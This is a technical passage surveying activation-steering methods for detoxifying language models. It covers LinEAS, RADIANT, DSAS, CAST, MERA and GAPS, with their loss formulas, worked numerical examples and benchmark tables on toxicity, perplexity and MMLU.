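| Value kept for each coordinate | Flagged by classifier | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 53.1% |
| Average over tokens | 0.70% | 51.9% |
| Last token | 0.47% | 48.5% |
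| Lowest value | 0.77% | 45.9% |
| Highest value | 1.80% | 47.0% |

The lowest and highest values are poor choices because a map fitted to extremes is then applied to ordinary tokens, whose values are less extreme. Using the last token, as Singh and colleagues did for GPT-2, reduced toxicity slightly more than using the average, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 1.2. A map fitted to one token per sentence is also noisier than one fitted to an average over all tokens, and because the map is applied at many layers here, its errors can build up.

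## LinEAS: training the maps of all layers together

LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), developed by largely the same Apple researchers as AcT, keeps the straight-line maps of Linear-AcT but trains them all at once, so a mismatch in a late layer can change a map in an early one. According to *LinEAS*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, fitting the maps layer by layer causes unintended shifts when the steered model processes text outside the fitting sample. The paper first appeared as *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. Maiorca, one of its co-authors, restates the conference version and gives its newest figures in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026).

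### A loss that covers every layer

LinEAS measures how far the steered model's activations on toxic text still are from the target distribution. It runs n toxic sentences through the model with the maps in place, and n non-toxic sentences through the original model. Each sentence yields one value for every coordinate of every steered layer. For a given layer ℓ and coordinate k, write u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ for the sorted toxic values after the map and v₁ ≤ … ≤ vₙ for the sorted non-toxic values. The loss is

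L = Σ_ℓ Σ_k (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)².

The part after the first two sums is the one-dimensional squared Wasserstein-2 distance, so L adds up these distances over all coordinates of all steered layers. Training adjusts the slope ω and constant β of every map to make L small.

A small example with one coordinate and two layers shows how joint training can help. Each map can only add a constant. In the first layer, the toxic values are 0, 0 and 3, and the non-toxic ones are −1, 0 and 1. Between the layers, the model replaces negative values with zero. A map fitted to the first layer alone subtracts 1, which matches the averages and leaves a mean squared distance of 0.67. In the second layer, the toxic values are then 0, 0 and 2, and the non-toxic ones are 0, 0 and 1. The best constant there leaves a distance of 0.22, for a total of 0.89. Joint training instead subtracts 1.18 in the first layer. This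 raises the first layer's distance to 0.70 but lowers the second's to 0.15, so the total falls to 0.85.

The gain exists only because a constant cannot match either layer exactly. If each map could match its own layer exactly, fitting the maps in order would already bring L to zero.

LinEAS also differs from AcT by sending only the toxic sentences through the maps during training. In the earlier example, where the toxic average was 2 and the non-toxic average was 0, AcT's second map subtracted 2 again, whereas LinEAS would learn to subtract 2 only once. However, the loss L doesn't measure how the maps change non-toxic sentences. The finished maps act on all text, so in this example they would move ordinary text from 0 to −2 without increasing L. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* describes a later, adaptive version of LinEAS that adds a penalty for such changes.

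L compares each coordinate separately, so it misses differences in correlation within a layer, but later layers can partly compensate. If two coordinates each have variance 1, their sum has variance 3.6 when their correlation is +0.8 and 0.4 when it is −0.8. A later layer that adds the two coordinates turns the difference in correlation into a difference in spread, which L measures. Maiorca reports that Sinkhorn divergences, which use entropic regularisation to compare whole clouds, gave worse results than the sum over coordinates. This fits the earlier point about estimating high-dimensional clouds from few samples.

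### One training step

Each training step has four parts:

1. The program runs the toxic sentences through the steered model and records the activations after each map. It can compute the non-toxic activations once, in advance, because the original model produces them.
2. It sorts the values of each coordinate and computes L.
3. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, gives the derivative of L with respect to every slope and constant. These derivatives include the effect of early maps on later layers. The model's own weights stay fixed.
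4. The program subtracts each derivative, multiplied by a learning rate, from the corresponding slope or constant.

In the earlier example, the toxic activations are 1 and 3 and the non-toxic ones are 0 and 2. A single map with slope 1 and constant 0 leaves the toxic activations unchanged, so both gaps are 1. The derivative of the squared distance with respect to the constant is twice the average gap, or 2. The derivative with respect to the slope is twice the average of each gap times its activation, or 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the constant to −0.2 and the slope to 0.6. The map then sends 1 to 0.4 and 3 to 1.6, which lowers the squared distance from 1 to 0.16.

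The exact solution is a slope of 1 and a constant of −1, which is quite different from the map after one step. Further steps bring the map closer to it slowly. The number of steps therefore affects the resulting map, even when the loss is low. Apple's code for *LinEAS* trains the toxicity maps for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, using all the available sentences in each step.

### Toxicity after training on 32 sentences of each kind

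The main experiment uses only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. In the first version of the paper, Rodríguez and colleagues tested four models: Gemma 2 2B, DeepSeek 7B, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Maiorca's table covers all except DeepSeek.

The models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and answered the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder test set. The RoBERTa classifier from the AcT experiments flagged toxic outputs. Without steering, it flagged 3% to 4% of outputs on RealToxicityPrompts and 13% to 25% on TET.

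Besides ITI-C and Linear-AcT, the comparison includes four other methods:

- Prompting puts the sentence "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt.
- CAA is the mean shift, here applied to the residual stream in every layer.
- ReFT (representation fine-tuning) trains small, low-rank changes to the residual stream.
- LoFIT-RL uses reinforcement learning to train small changes to the model's activations. Its training signal comes from the RoBERTa classifier that also scores the final test. It is therefore less a competitor than an estimate of what is possible with much better information.

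| | Flagged, RealToxicityPrompts | Flagged, TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.0% |
| LoFIT-RL | 0.40% | 1.76% | 15.43 | 52.2% |
| Prompting | 4.60% | 12.32% | 14.81 | 53.2% |
| CAA, all layers | 0.80% | 2.44% | 23.52 | 26.9% |
| ReFT | 2.85% | 11.15% | 19.93 | 49.0% |
| ITI-C | 1.17% | 7.15% | 14.00 | 52.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.4% |
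| LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.2% |
| **Qwen 2.5 1.5B** | 3.00% | 23.09% | 13.67 | 61.0% |
| LoFIT-RL | 0.37% | 4.36% | 14.12 | 59.7% |
| Prompting | 4.07% | 21.02% | 13.65 | 61.0% |
| CAA, all layers | 1.15% | 5.77% | 19.30 | 37.7% |
| ReFT | 2.57% | 18.17% | 15.58 | 58.8% |
| ITI-C | 1.87% | 18.16% | 12.39 | 60.9% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50% | 13.88% | 13.88 | 60.1% |
| LinEAS | 1.07% | 12.70% | 14.10 | 60.0% |
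| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 3.92% | 25.16% | 10.67 | 74.3% |
| LoFIT-RL | 1.10% | 7.11% | 10.91 | 73.9% |
| Prompting | 6.80% | 21.22% | 10.65 | 74.2% |
| CAA, all layers | 1.20% | 9.25% | 12.83 | 48.6% |
| ReFT | 3.33% | 20.38% | 13.80 | 70.4% |
| ITI-C | 2.63% | 19.98% | 9.63 | 74.1% |
| Linear-AcT | 2.72% | 21.64% | 11.42 | 72.2% |
| LinEAS | 1.95% | 14.95% | 10.91 | 73.7% |

LinEAS removed more toxicity than every other method that left the model usable, except LoFIT-RL. On Gemma it cut the share of flagged outputs on RealToxicityPrompts 5.5-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for Linear-AcT. Over four runs of 1,000 prompts, that is about 29 flagged texts for LinEAS and 64 for Linear-AcT, a difference too large to be due to chance. On Qwen 1.5B the counts are about 43 and 60, a difference that chance could produce. LinEAS raised Gemma's Wikipedia perplexity by 0.67, while Linear-AcT did not raise it.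 MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point on all three models.

ITI-C, which adds fixed vectors, did better than Linear-AcT on Gemma by all four measures. It also lowered Wikipedia perplexity below the unsteered model's on all three models. With so few sentences, fitting a slope for each coordinate did not give Linear-AcT a consistent advantage over a fixed vector. The comparison leaves out Mean-AcT, the carefully fitted mean shift that matched Linear-AcT in the earlier experiments, so it is unclear how much of LinEAS's advantage comes from training the layers jointly and how much, if any, from the slopes.

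Prompting made all three models more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, especially Qwen 7B, and only slightly less toxic on TET. This is probably because they are base models, which continue text and have not been specifically trained to follow instructions. The result therefore provides little evidence about how prompting affects chat models.

LoFIT-RL reduces toxicity much more than LinEAS, while worsening perplexity and MMLU accuracy by a similar amount. The first version of the paper used a weaker reinforcement-learning baseline, which trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of additional weights). LinEAS matched or beat that baseline on RealToxicityPrompts with Gemma and Qwen 1.5B, but not on TET. LoFIT-RL is less stable than LinEAS, however. When Maiorca and his co-authors varied the number of sentences from 1 to 1,024 on Qwen 7B with fixed training settings, LoFIT-RL diverged above 128, while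 LinEAS was steady from 32 upwards.

The researchers also asked people to compare the quality of continuations from LinEAS, Linear-AcT, ITI and the unsteered model. Participants preferred LinEAS in 57.7% of cases, Linear-AcT in 18.4% and ITI in 11.7%. This is useful evidence because perplexity and MMLU do not directly measure whether the steered text reads well.

### How the mean shift destroyed DeepSeek's output

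CAA has some of the lowest toxicity scores in the table, but it cut Gemma's MMLU accuracy to about the level of random guessing. The clearest example of low toxicity in a damaged model is the collapse of DeepSeek 7B described earlier. Its perplexity was above 1,000, with 0.07% of outputs flagged on RealToxicityPrompts and a drop from 18.62% to 0.33% on TET. LinEAS left 2.30% of outputs flagged on RealToxicityPrompts and 12.09% on TET, while perplexity (8.38) and MMLU accuracy (48.1%) were almost unchanged.

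Maiorca points out that CAA and ReFT are designed for paired data, such as a toxic sentence and a polite version of it, and that the toxicity data contain no such pairs. Pairing does not change the formula for a mean shift, since the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the two sets' averages. But pairing does help ensure that the two sets differ in toxicity but not in topic or length.

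The accumulation of shifts probably matters more. A vector added to the residual stream in one layer is still there in the next. Suppose a coordinate has a toxic average of 2 and a non-toxic average of 0, and all of DeepSeek's 30 layers pass it on unchanged. Thirty shifts fitted separately on the unsteered model each subtract 2, so the toxic average ends up at −58. The changed values also alter what real layers compute, so the actual result would differ. This explanation fits the finding that a shift at the middle layer alone left the model largely intact.

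Noise in the small sample also contributes, except for DeepSeek. With 1,024 sentences of each kind, the all-layer mean shift lowered Gemma's MMLU accuracy only to 46.4%, rather than 26.9%, and Qwen 7B's to 68.6%, rather than 48.6%. DeepSeek's perplexity stayed above 1,000 even then.

### Where joint training helps most

In the main table, LinEAS changes normalisation outputs, while ITI-C and Linear-AcT change attention outputs, because each method uses the placement that worked best for it overall. The first version of the paper also reports results for both placements of each method. The next table gives the share of outputs flagged on RealToxicityPrompts, again with 32 sentences of each kind.

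| | Unsteered | Normalisation, Linear-AcT | Normalisation, LinEAS | Attention, Linear-AcT | Attention, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.00% | 1.35% | 0.73% | 1.60% | 2.10% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 4.30% | 5.62% | 2.30% | 2.23% | 2.30% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.00% | 2.75% | 1.07% | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.92% | 2.77% | 1.88% | 2.25% | 2.00% |

Joint training made a large difference at the normalisation outputs, where Linear-AcT barely helped Qwen 1.5B and made DeepSeek more toxic, while LinEAS reduced toxicity on every model. At the attention outputs, the two methods were about equal, though Linear-AcT was somewhat better on Gemma. On TET, LinEAS beat Linear-AcT at these outputs on the other three models, but on Qwen 7B it also raised Wikipedia perplexity to 12.52, compared with 10.77 for Linear-AcT. LinEAS is therefore useful mainly because its results depend less on which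 outputs are modified, and it helps much less when a developer already knows that attention outputs work well for a model.

The difference between LinEAS and Linear-AcT on Qwen 7B also depends on the version of the paper. For Linear-AcT, the first version has 2.25% of outputs flagged on RealToxicityPrompts and 16.04% on TET, while Maiorca's table has 2.72% and 21.64%. The figures for LinEAS hardly changed, so its lead on TET grew from 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points. Maiorca's figures for Linear-AcT are close to the first version's results at normalisation outputs, 2.77% and 20.57%. A change of placement may therefore explain the increase, although Maiorca lists attention outputs as the placement for this method.

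More data also narrows the gap. The table below uses results from the first version of the paper to show how the share flagged on TET changed when the number of sentences of each kind rose from 32 to 1,024.

| | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.15% → 2.68% | 7.76% → 6.08% | 4.02% → 3.46% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 15.18% → 10.70% | 11.08% → 9.39% | 12.09% → 9.49% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 18.16% → 15.50% | 13.88% → 11.61% | 12.70% → 12.56% |
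| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.68% → 18.18% | 16.04% → 13.60% | 15.39% → 13.92% |

With 1,024 sentences, Linear-AcT matched or beat LinEAS on three of the four models. On Gemma, ITI-C did best, with 0.30% of outputs flagged on RealToxicityPrompts compared with 0.95% for LinEAS, lower perplexity (14.65 against 15.82) and higher MMLU accuracy (52.0% against 51.3%). The caption of the original table describes LinEAS as outperforming all other methods on TET "by a large margin", which the figures contradict. They do support the narrower claim that LinEAS needs fewer sentences. On Gemma and Qwen 1.5B, its results with 32 sentences were already close to those with 1,024.

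### Changing only one coordinate in a hundred

Without further constraints, training changes nearly every coordinate, and many of these changes are noise. With 32 sentences of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.25 standard deviations, so training will typically shift a coordinate unrelated to toxicity by about that much. With 1,024 sentences of each kind, the standard error is only 0.04, which may be why the layer-by-layer methods improve with more data.

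LinEAS can remove small changes by adding a penalty to the loss:

L + γ Σ_ℓ [ Σ_k (|ω_k − 1| + |β_k|) + √d (‖ω − 1‖ + ‖β‖) ].

Here d is the number of coordinates in a layer, and the double bars denote the length of the vector of all the layer's slopes, each minus 1, or of all its constants. The weight γ controls how strongly the penalty pushes the maps towards slope 1 and constant 0, which would change nothing.

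The sum over single coordinates switches off individual maps. After each training step, the program moves ω − 1 and β towards zero by a fixed threshold, and sets any value already closer than that to zero. With a threshold of 0.05, the map from the training example, with slope 0.6 and constant −0.2, would get a slope of 0.65 and a constant of −0.15. A map with slope 1.02 and constant −0.03 would no longer change its input. The terms with double bars do the same to whole layers, so training can leave an entire layer unchanged.

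The results in the main table use γ = 0, which means no penalty. Maiorca and his co-authors also tested Qwen 7B with γ raised in steps up to 0.1. When only about 1% of the coordinates (roughly 1,000 out of 100,000) still had active maps, toxicity was about as low as with all of them, while Wikipedia perplexity was lower and MMLU accuracy was higher. Most of the corrections were therefore unnecessary for detoxification and somewhat hurt the model's general performance. In the first version of the paper, 1% to 5% of coordinates were enough when the researchers trained on 1,024 sentences.

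In the first version, an experiment on topics suggests that jointly trained maps also interfere less with each other. Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate maps on Gemma for five concepts, including elephants and fishing, and then applied two of them in succession. Both concepts appeared in 19% of the stories with penalised LinEAS maps, in 16% with unpenalised ones and in only 1.3% with Linear-AcT, and several of the Linear-AcT texts were barely readable. Asking the model for both concepts worked 17% of the time, so the penalised maps had only a small advantage over prompting. Linear-AcT was better at adding a single concept, succeeding in 82% of texts against 73% for LinEAS without the penalty.

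### Training time

Joint training takes longer because every step runs the toxic sentences through the model and then backpropagates through all the layers. For Qwen 7B with 32 sentences of each kind, Maiorca gives these times on one Nvidia A100 processor:

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 30 seconds |
| ITI | 37 seconds |
| LinEAS, 1,000 steps | 500 seconds |
| LoFIT-RL | 27,300 seconds |

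Training takes about eight minutes with LinEAS, compared with more than seven and a half hours with LoFIT-RL. The finished LinEAS maps have the same form as those of Linear-AcT, so LinEAS needs more computation than Linear-AcT only during training.

Training for too long can damage the model. On Qwen 7B with 32 sentences, 100 steps reduced toxicity only mildly, while 10,000 steps gradually worsened perplexity and MMLU accuracy. Maiorca attributes the damage to overfitting, in which the maps adapt to accidental features of the 32 sentences. Developers can't detect this from L, which can keep falling on the training sentences while the model gets worse on other text, so they have to test the model on separate text to decide when to stop.

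## Steering only when toxicity is detected

AcT and LinEAS apply their maps to every activation, although most of the text a language model writes is harmless. Singh and colleagues' nearest-mean rule was more selective, but it let much of the toxicity through. Two later methods use trained classifiers. Distributional Surgery applies a transport map only to the activations its classifier flags. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) scales any existing map by the estimated probability that the current activation is toxic.

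### Distributional Surgery: a vote among attention heads

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, call their method RADIANT. The paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a volume from a conference on language processing. Like ITI, RADIANT changes the outputs of attention heads. For each head, the researchers train a linear classifier that turns an activation a into a probability of toxicity,

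p(a) = sigmoid(ϑ + θ · a), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

They train it with a "risk-aware" loss:

(average p on harmless texts) + α × (average of 1 − p on toxic texts).

The two averages are smooth versions of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, and an α above 1 gives misses more weight. Suppose α is 2.5. A classifier that averages 0.3 on harmless texts and 0.8 on toxic ones has a loss of 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. One that gives higher scores, averaging 0.5 and 0.95, has a loss of 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.625, so training favours it.

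A layer flags a text as toxic if enough of its heads vote "toxic". The researchers set the required number of votes to keep misses low and consider false alarms only to break ties. They then pick the layer that detects toxicity best. When that layer flags a text, RADIANT changes only the heads that voted "toxic". Working in a single layer avoids a problem with ITI, whose changes in early layers shift later activations away from those the classifiers were trained on.

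### How RADIANT's map relates to optimal transport

The mean-and-covariance map sends toxic activations to the distribution of non-toxic ones. RADIANT instead looks for the nearest distribution that its own classifier would accept. Let mₛ and Σₛ be the mean and covariance of the flagged activations, and μ and Σ those of the activations after the move. For each head, the researchers solve

minimise |μ − mₛ|² + ‖Σ^(1/2) − Σₛ^(1/2)‖²

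subject to: the classifier labels a moved activation harmless with probability at least 1 − γ.

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If both distributions are Gaussian, the condition becomes

ϑ + θ · μ + Γ√(θᵀΣθ) ≤ 0,

where Γ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction 1 − γ of a bell curve lies. The mean of the moved activations must therefore lie at least Γ standard deviations inside the harmless side of the classifier's boundary. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, and a solver needs about 50 seconds per head for Llama 7B.

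Once the solver has found μ and Σ, the map is T(a) = μ + W(a − mₛ), where W is the Gaussian formula given earlier with Σ in place of Σₜ. This map is the exact optimal transport between the two Gaussians, but the choice of target is approximate because the solver minimises an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them. The bound equals the squared distance if the two covariance matrices stretch space along the same axes, and is larger otherwise.

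In the earlier one-coordinate example, toxic activations have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, non-toxic ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the classifier's boundary is at 1. With γ = 5%, Γ is about 1.64. The smallest change that satisfies the classifier moves every flagged activation to exactly 1, which erases all differences between them. To prevent this, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues recommend requiring the moved activations to have at least the spread of the non-toxic ones. The moved activations then have mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.5, close to the target of the mean-and-covariance map.

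In their experiments, however, the researchers tune Γ directly and choose 15, which corresponds to a γ below 10⁻⁵⁰. In the example, this would put the new mean at −6.5, 13 non-toxic standard deviations beyond the non-toxic mean. How far real activations overshoot depends on the head, and the paper does not measure it. But at this setting, Γ just controls how strong the steering is, and the probability guarantee means little. The Gaussian assumption also fails along the classifier's own direction, because every flagged activation lies on the same side of the boundary.

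### RADIANT's results on GPT-2 Large

The toxicity test repeats the one by Singh and colleagues. RADIANT lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.39 to 0.27 and toxicity probability from 0.25 to 0.09, while generation perplexity rose from 24.66 to 27.10. The selective mean-and-covariance map had reached 0.29 and 0.09 with a perplexity of 30.7, and ITI 0.31 and 0.12 with a perplexity of 33.12. RADIANT therefore removed about as much toxicity as the mean-and-covariance map at a lower perplexity, but DExperts did much better on toxicity (0.21 and 0.02) at the same perplexity as RADIANT.

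The figures for the unsteered model and both of Singh and colleagues' maps are identical to those in the earlier paper, so Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues probably copied them. If so, changes in Perspective API may again distort the comparison. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues also don't report Wikipedia perplexity or MMLU for this experiment, so it is unclear how well the classifiers prevent steering from degrading ordinary text.

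The only reported detection rates come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the classifiers detect false answers. With α at 1, the average classifier for Llama 7B missed 32% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 32% of the true ones. With α at 2.5, the value also used for toxicity, it missed almost none but flagged 78% of the true answers. The vote among heads may filter out some of these false alarms. Still, if the toxicity classifiers behave similarly, RADIANT is much less selective than its design suggests.

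Another TruthfulQA experiment separates the effect of detection from that of the map. The score, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, was 26.5% for ITI and 40.4% for RADIANT. Applying ITI's fixed shifts to the heads RADIANT selected gave 26.9%, and applying RADIANT's maps to ITI's heads gave 36.7%, so most of the gain on this task came from the map. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on toxicity.

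### DSAS: a gate for any map

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, first published *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* in December 2025. The figures below come from their revision of July 2026. DSAS adds a gate to each steered layer, a number h(a) between 0 and 1 that says how much of the map to apply:

a′ = (1 − h(a)) a + h(a) T(a).

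T can be any steering map at any strength λ. For the mean shift, the formula becomes a′ = a + h(a) λ (mₜ − mₛ).

The gate is a logistic regression, with the same form as RADIANT's classifiers. It is trained on toxic sentences and a control set of text that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, the researchers use 32 toxic and 32 control sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and another 32 non-toxic sentences as the target for the map. They average each sentence's activations over its tokens because individual tokens have no labels. With 64 sentences and thousands of coordinates, a linear classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by chance, so they first reduce the activations to five dimensions. During generation, the gate acts on each token separately. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this made generation 2% to 6% slower than with the plain mean shift.

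The earlier two-coordinate example had a toxic mean of (4, 1) and a non-toxic mean of (1, 3), so the mean shift adds (−3, 2). Suppose that training produced the gate

h(a) = sigmoid(1.5a₁ − a₂ − 1.75),

which is 0.5 midway between the means. The next table follows three invented inputs through it at λ = 1.

| Input so far | Activation | Gate h | After the plain mean shift | After DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
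| "Whisk the eggs and add the" | (1, 2) | 0.10 | (−2, 4) | (0.71, 2.19) |
| "Shut up, you worthless" | (5, 1) | 0.99 | (2, 3) | (2.03, 2.98) |
| "The teacher explained why 'idiot' is an" | (3, 1.5) | 0.78 | (0, 3.5) | (0.67, 3.05) |

DSAS barely changes the recipe's activation but applies almost the full shift to the insult's. It also applies most of the shift to the third input, which is harmless, because its activation resembles that of an insult.

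The gate also limits how corrections add up across layers. If the next layer left the insult's shifted activation unchanged, the gate there would be only 0.16 and would apply a small further correction. The plain mean shift would move the activation by the full (−3, 2) again. Such accumulated shifts probably ruined DeepSeek's output in the LinEAS experiments. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues mention that earlier steering lowers later gates, but they did not test DSAS on DeepSeek.

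DSAS usually works best at strengths above 1, even though λ = 1 should in theory be full transport. The researchers explain that the maps connect averages over whole sentences, whereas DSAS moves individual tokens that look toxic. On Gemma 2 2B, the mean of the tokens with gates above 0.75 was 2.84 times as far from the mean of those below 0.25 as the toxic sentence mean was from the non-toxic one. This supports a higher strength, but the ratio is probably inflated, because picking tokens from the two ends of the classifier's scale widens the gap by itself. The ratio also doesn't account for the maps' slopes. At λ = 2.84 and a gate of 1, any map with a slope below about 0.65 would reverse the order of the activations.

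### Training the gate together with LinEAS

A developer can add DSAS to LinEAS maps that are already trained, or train the gates and maps together. The joint version, E2E-DSAS, adds the gate's weights to the parameters trained in LinEAS. For this version, the researchers drop the reduction to five dimensions and try two gate functions, sigmoid and ReLU. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and has no upper limit.

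The LinEAS loss does not depend on how the gate acts on harmless text, so training with it cannot make the gate stay closed there. Suppose again that the toxic average in one coordinate is 2, the non-toxic average is 0, and the map subtracts 2. With a gate of h on toxic text, the squared distance is (2 − 2h)², so training raises h towards 1. It can do this by raising the gate's constant term, which also opens the gate on harmless text, and the loss does not penalize that. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the strengths end up close to 1 for all activations, which turns the method back into ordinary LinEAS. The loss does not force this result, since a gate of 0.5 and a map that subtracts 4 would match the target equally well.

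To keep the gate closed on harmless text, they add a penalty:

total loss = LinEAS loss + γ × (average squared change in the control activations, summed over layers).

This γ is unrelated to the tolerance in RADIANT. The penalty needs no transport distance because it can compare each control sentence directly with its own unsteered version. In the example, a gate of g on harmless text moves that text's average from 0 to −2g and adds 4g² to the loss at γ = 1. The total loss is lowest when the gate is 1 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text. If the gate had to take the same value on both, the loss would be lowest at 0.5.

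On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, raising the penalty γ from 0.02 to 1 reduced steering's damage to the model and left toxicity almost unchanged (12.3% and 12.4% of outputs). Wikipedia perplexity fell from 14.09 to 13.77, and MMLU accuracy rose from 59.9% to 60.6%. With γ at 50, the maps reduced toxicity only slightly, from 25.5% of outputs without steering to 23.1%.

### CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer

The DSAS experiments include three other methods that adapt steering to the input. One is CAST, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) developed in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* to make chat models refuse harmful requests. CAST measures how closely an activation aligns with a "condition vector", the main direction of variation among harmful and harmless prompts. If the alignment passes a threshold, CAST adds a fixed vector at every later generation step. On Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, refusals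 of harmful requests rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 0% to 2.2%.

MERA moves an activation by the smallest amount that brings a classifier's estimated probability of toxicity down to a chosen limit. If the probability is already below the limit, the activation stays unchanged. With the gate from the example as classifier and a limit of 0.5, the insult at (5, 1) would move to (2.81, 2.46), which is on the boundary, and the recipe would stay where it is. Like RADIANT, MERA uses the classifier to set how far an activation moves, but it treats each activation separately, without accounting for the distribution as a whole.

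*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the fixed vector with a learned matrix that computes a different shift for each activation. It constrains this shift to be zero for activations recorded on harmless prompts. With only 32 control sentences, the constraint covers at most 32 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so activations from new harmless text can still shift. The matrix also has far more parameters than a DSAS gate, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suspect that it overfits such small samples.

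The experiments applied the mean shift, ITI and LinEAS to attention outputs and tested all methods on the TET prompts, with four runs per setting. The table gives the share of outputs that the RoBERTa classifier flags as toxic, followed by Wikipedia perplexity. Each method's results are for the strength that reduced toxicity the most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value.

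| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.50% (13.65) | 18.53% (14.81) | 29.39% (10.66) |
| MERA | 13.23% (13.97) | 4.61% (14.87) | 15.28% (11.00) |
| CAST | 11.46% (14.28) | 14.07% (14.83) | 11.13% (11.12) |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42% (14.19) | 6.89% (15.33) | 16.32% (11.08) |
| Mean shift (CAA) | 13.67% (14.27) | 4.51% (15.52) | 14.19% (11.12) |
| Mean shift + DSAS | 8.64% (14.16) | 3.48% (14.78) | 9.79% (11.02) |
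| ITI | 16.50% (13.95) | 6.97% (14.98) | 18.76% (11.00) |
| ITI + DSAS | 11.79% (14.10) | 3.17% (14.90) | 13.84% (11.09) |
| LinEAS | 9.78% (13.95) | 6.50% (14.78) | 15.57% (11.04) |
| LinEAS + DSAS | 3.98% (14.32) | 2.26% (15.48) | 12.80% (11.09) |
| LinEAS + E2E-DSAS, ReLU | 5.18% (14.11) | 1.64% (15.40) | 12.89% (11.10) |
| LinEAS + E2E-DSAS, sigmoid | 6.11% (14.24) | 0.91% (15.47) | 14.83% (11.16) |

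DSAS reduced toxicity for all three base methods on all three models, in most cases by a quarter or more. The gated mean shift produced less toxicity than ungated LinEAS on every model. Gated LinEAS beat the gated mean shift on the two smaller models, but the gated mean shift had the lowest toxicity of all methods on Qwen 7B. Adding a gate therefore helped more consistently than replacing the fixed vector with a transport map. Gemma was the only model on which joint training was clearly better than adding a finished gate. MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 2.2 points in any row.

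Much of the gain depends on the higher strengths that the gate allows. With strengths fixed at λ = 1 for plain LinEAS and λ = 2 for the gated version, DSAS raised the share of toxic outputs on Gemma from 6.50% to 7.78%, while perplexity and MMLU improved slightly.

The baselines also differ from DSAS in more than their gates. CAST steered only layers 15 to 23 in this comparison, and its trigger rarely fired on Gemma, which explains its weak result there. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving both gates the same mean shift at a single layer. For each setting, they sampled 5,000 continuations of toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, under similar limits on perplexity and MMLU.

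| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS + GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

DSAS and CAST differ by only 9 toxic texts on Gemma and 25 on Qwen, which could be due to chance. Fereidouni and colleagues' own method, GAPS, adds a gate for each coordinate. It steers a coordinate only if that coordinate reliably separates toxic from non-toxic activations and its current value is more likely under a Gaussian fitted to the toxic activations than under one fitted to the non-toxic ones. The means and standard deviations of these Gaussians also define a one-dimensional Gaussian transport map, but GAPS uses them to decide when to apply a fixed shift. Fereidouni and colleagues tuned one of its thresholds on the Gemma toxicity test, so the 0.48% is probably somewhat optimistic.

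### Missed toxicity and false alarms

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their gates on 600 labelled comments held out from training, half of them toxic. The gates classified 76% to 80% correctly, depending on the model, and their probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. The paper does not give separate rates for misses and false alarms. If both were 22%, and 40 of every 1,000 texts were toxic, the gate would catch about 31 toxic texts and miss 9. It would also flag about 211 harmless texts, so nearly nine in ten of the texts it flagged would be harmless.

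A false alarm does less harm in DSAS than in an on/off method, because DSAS applies only part of the shift when detection is uncertain. On Gemma, Wikipedia perplexity was 14.78 with the gated mean shift and 14.81 without steering, a small difference. Wikipedia is an easy test, though, because its sentences seldom contain insults.

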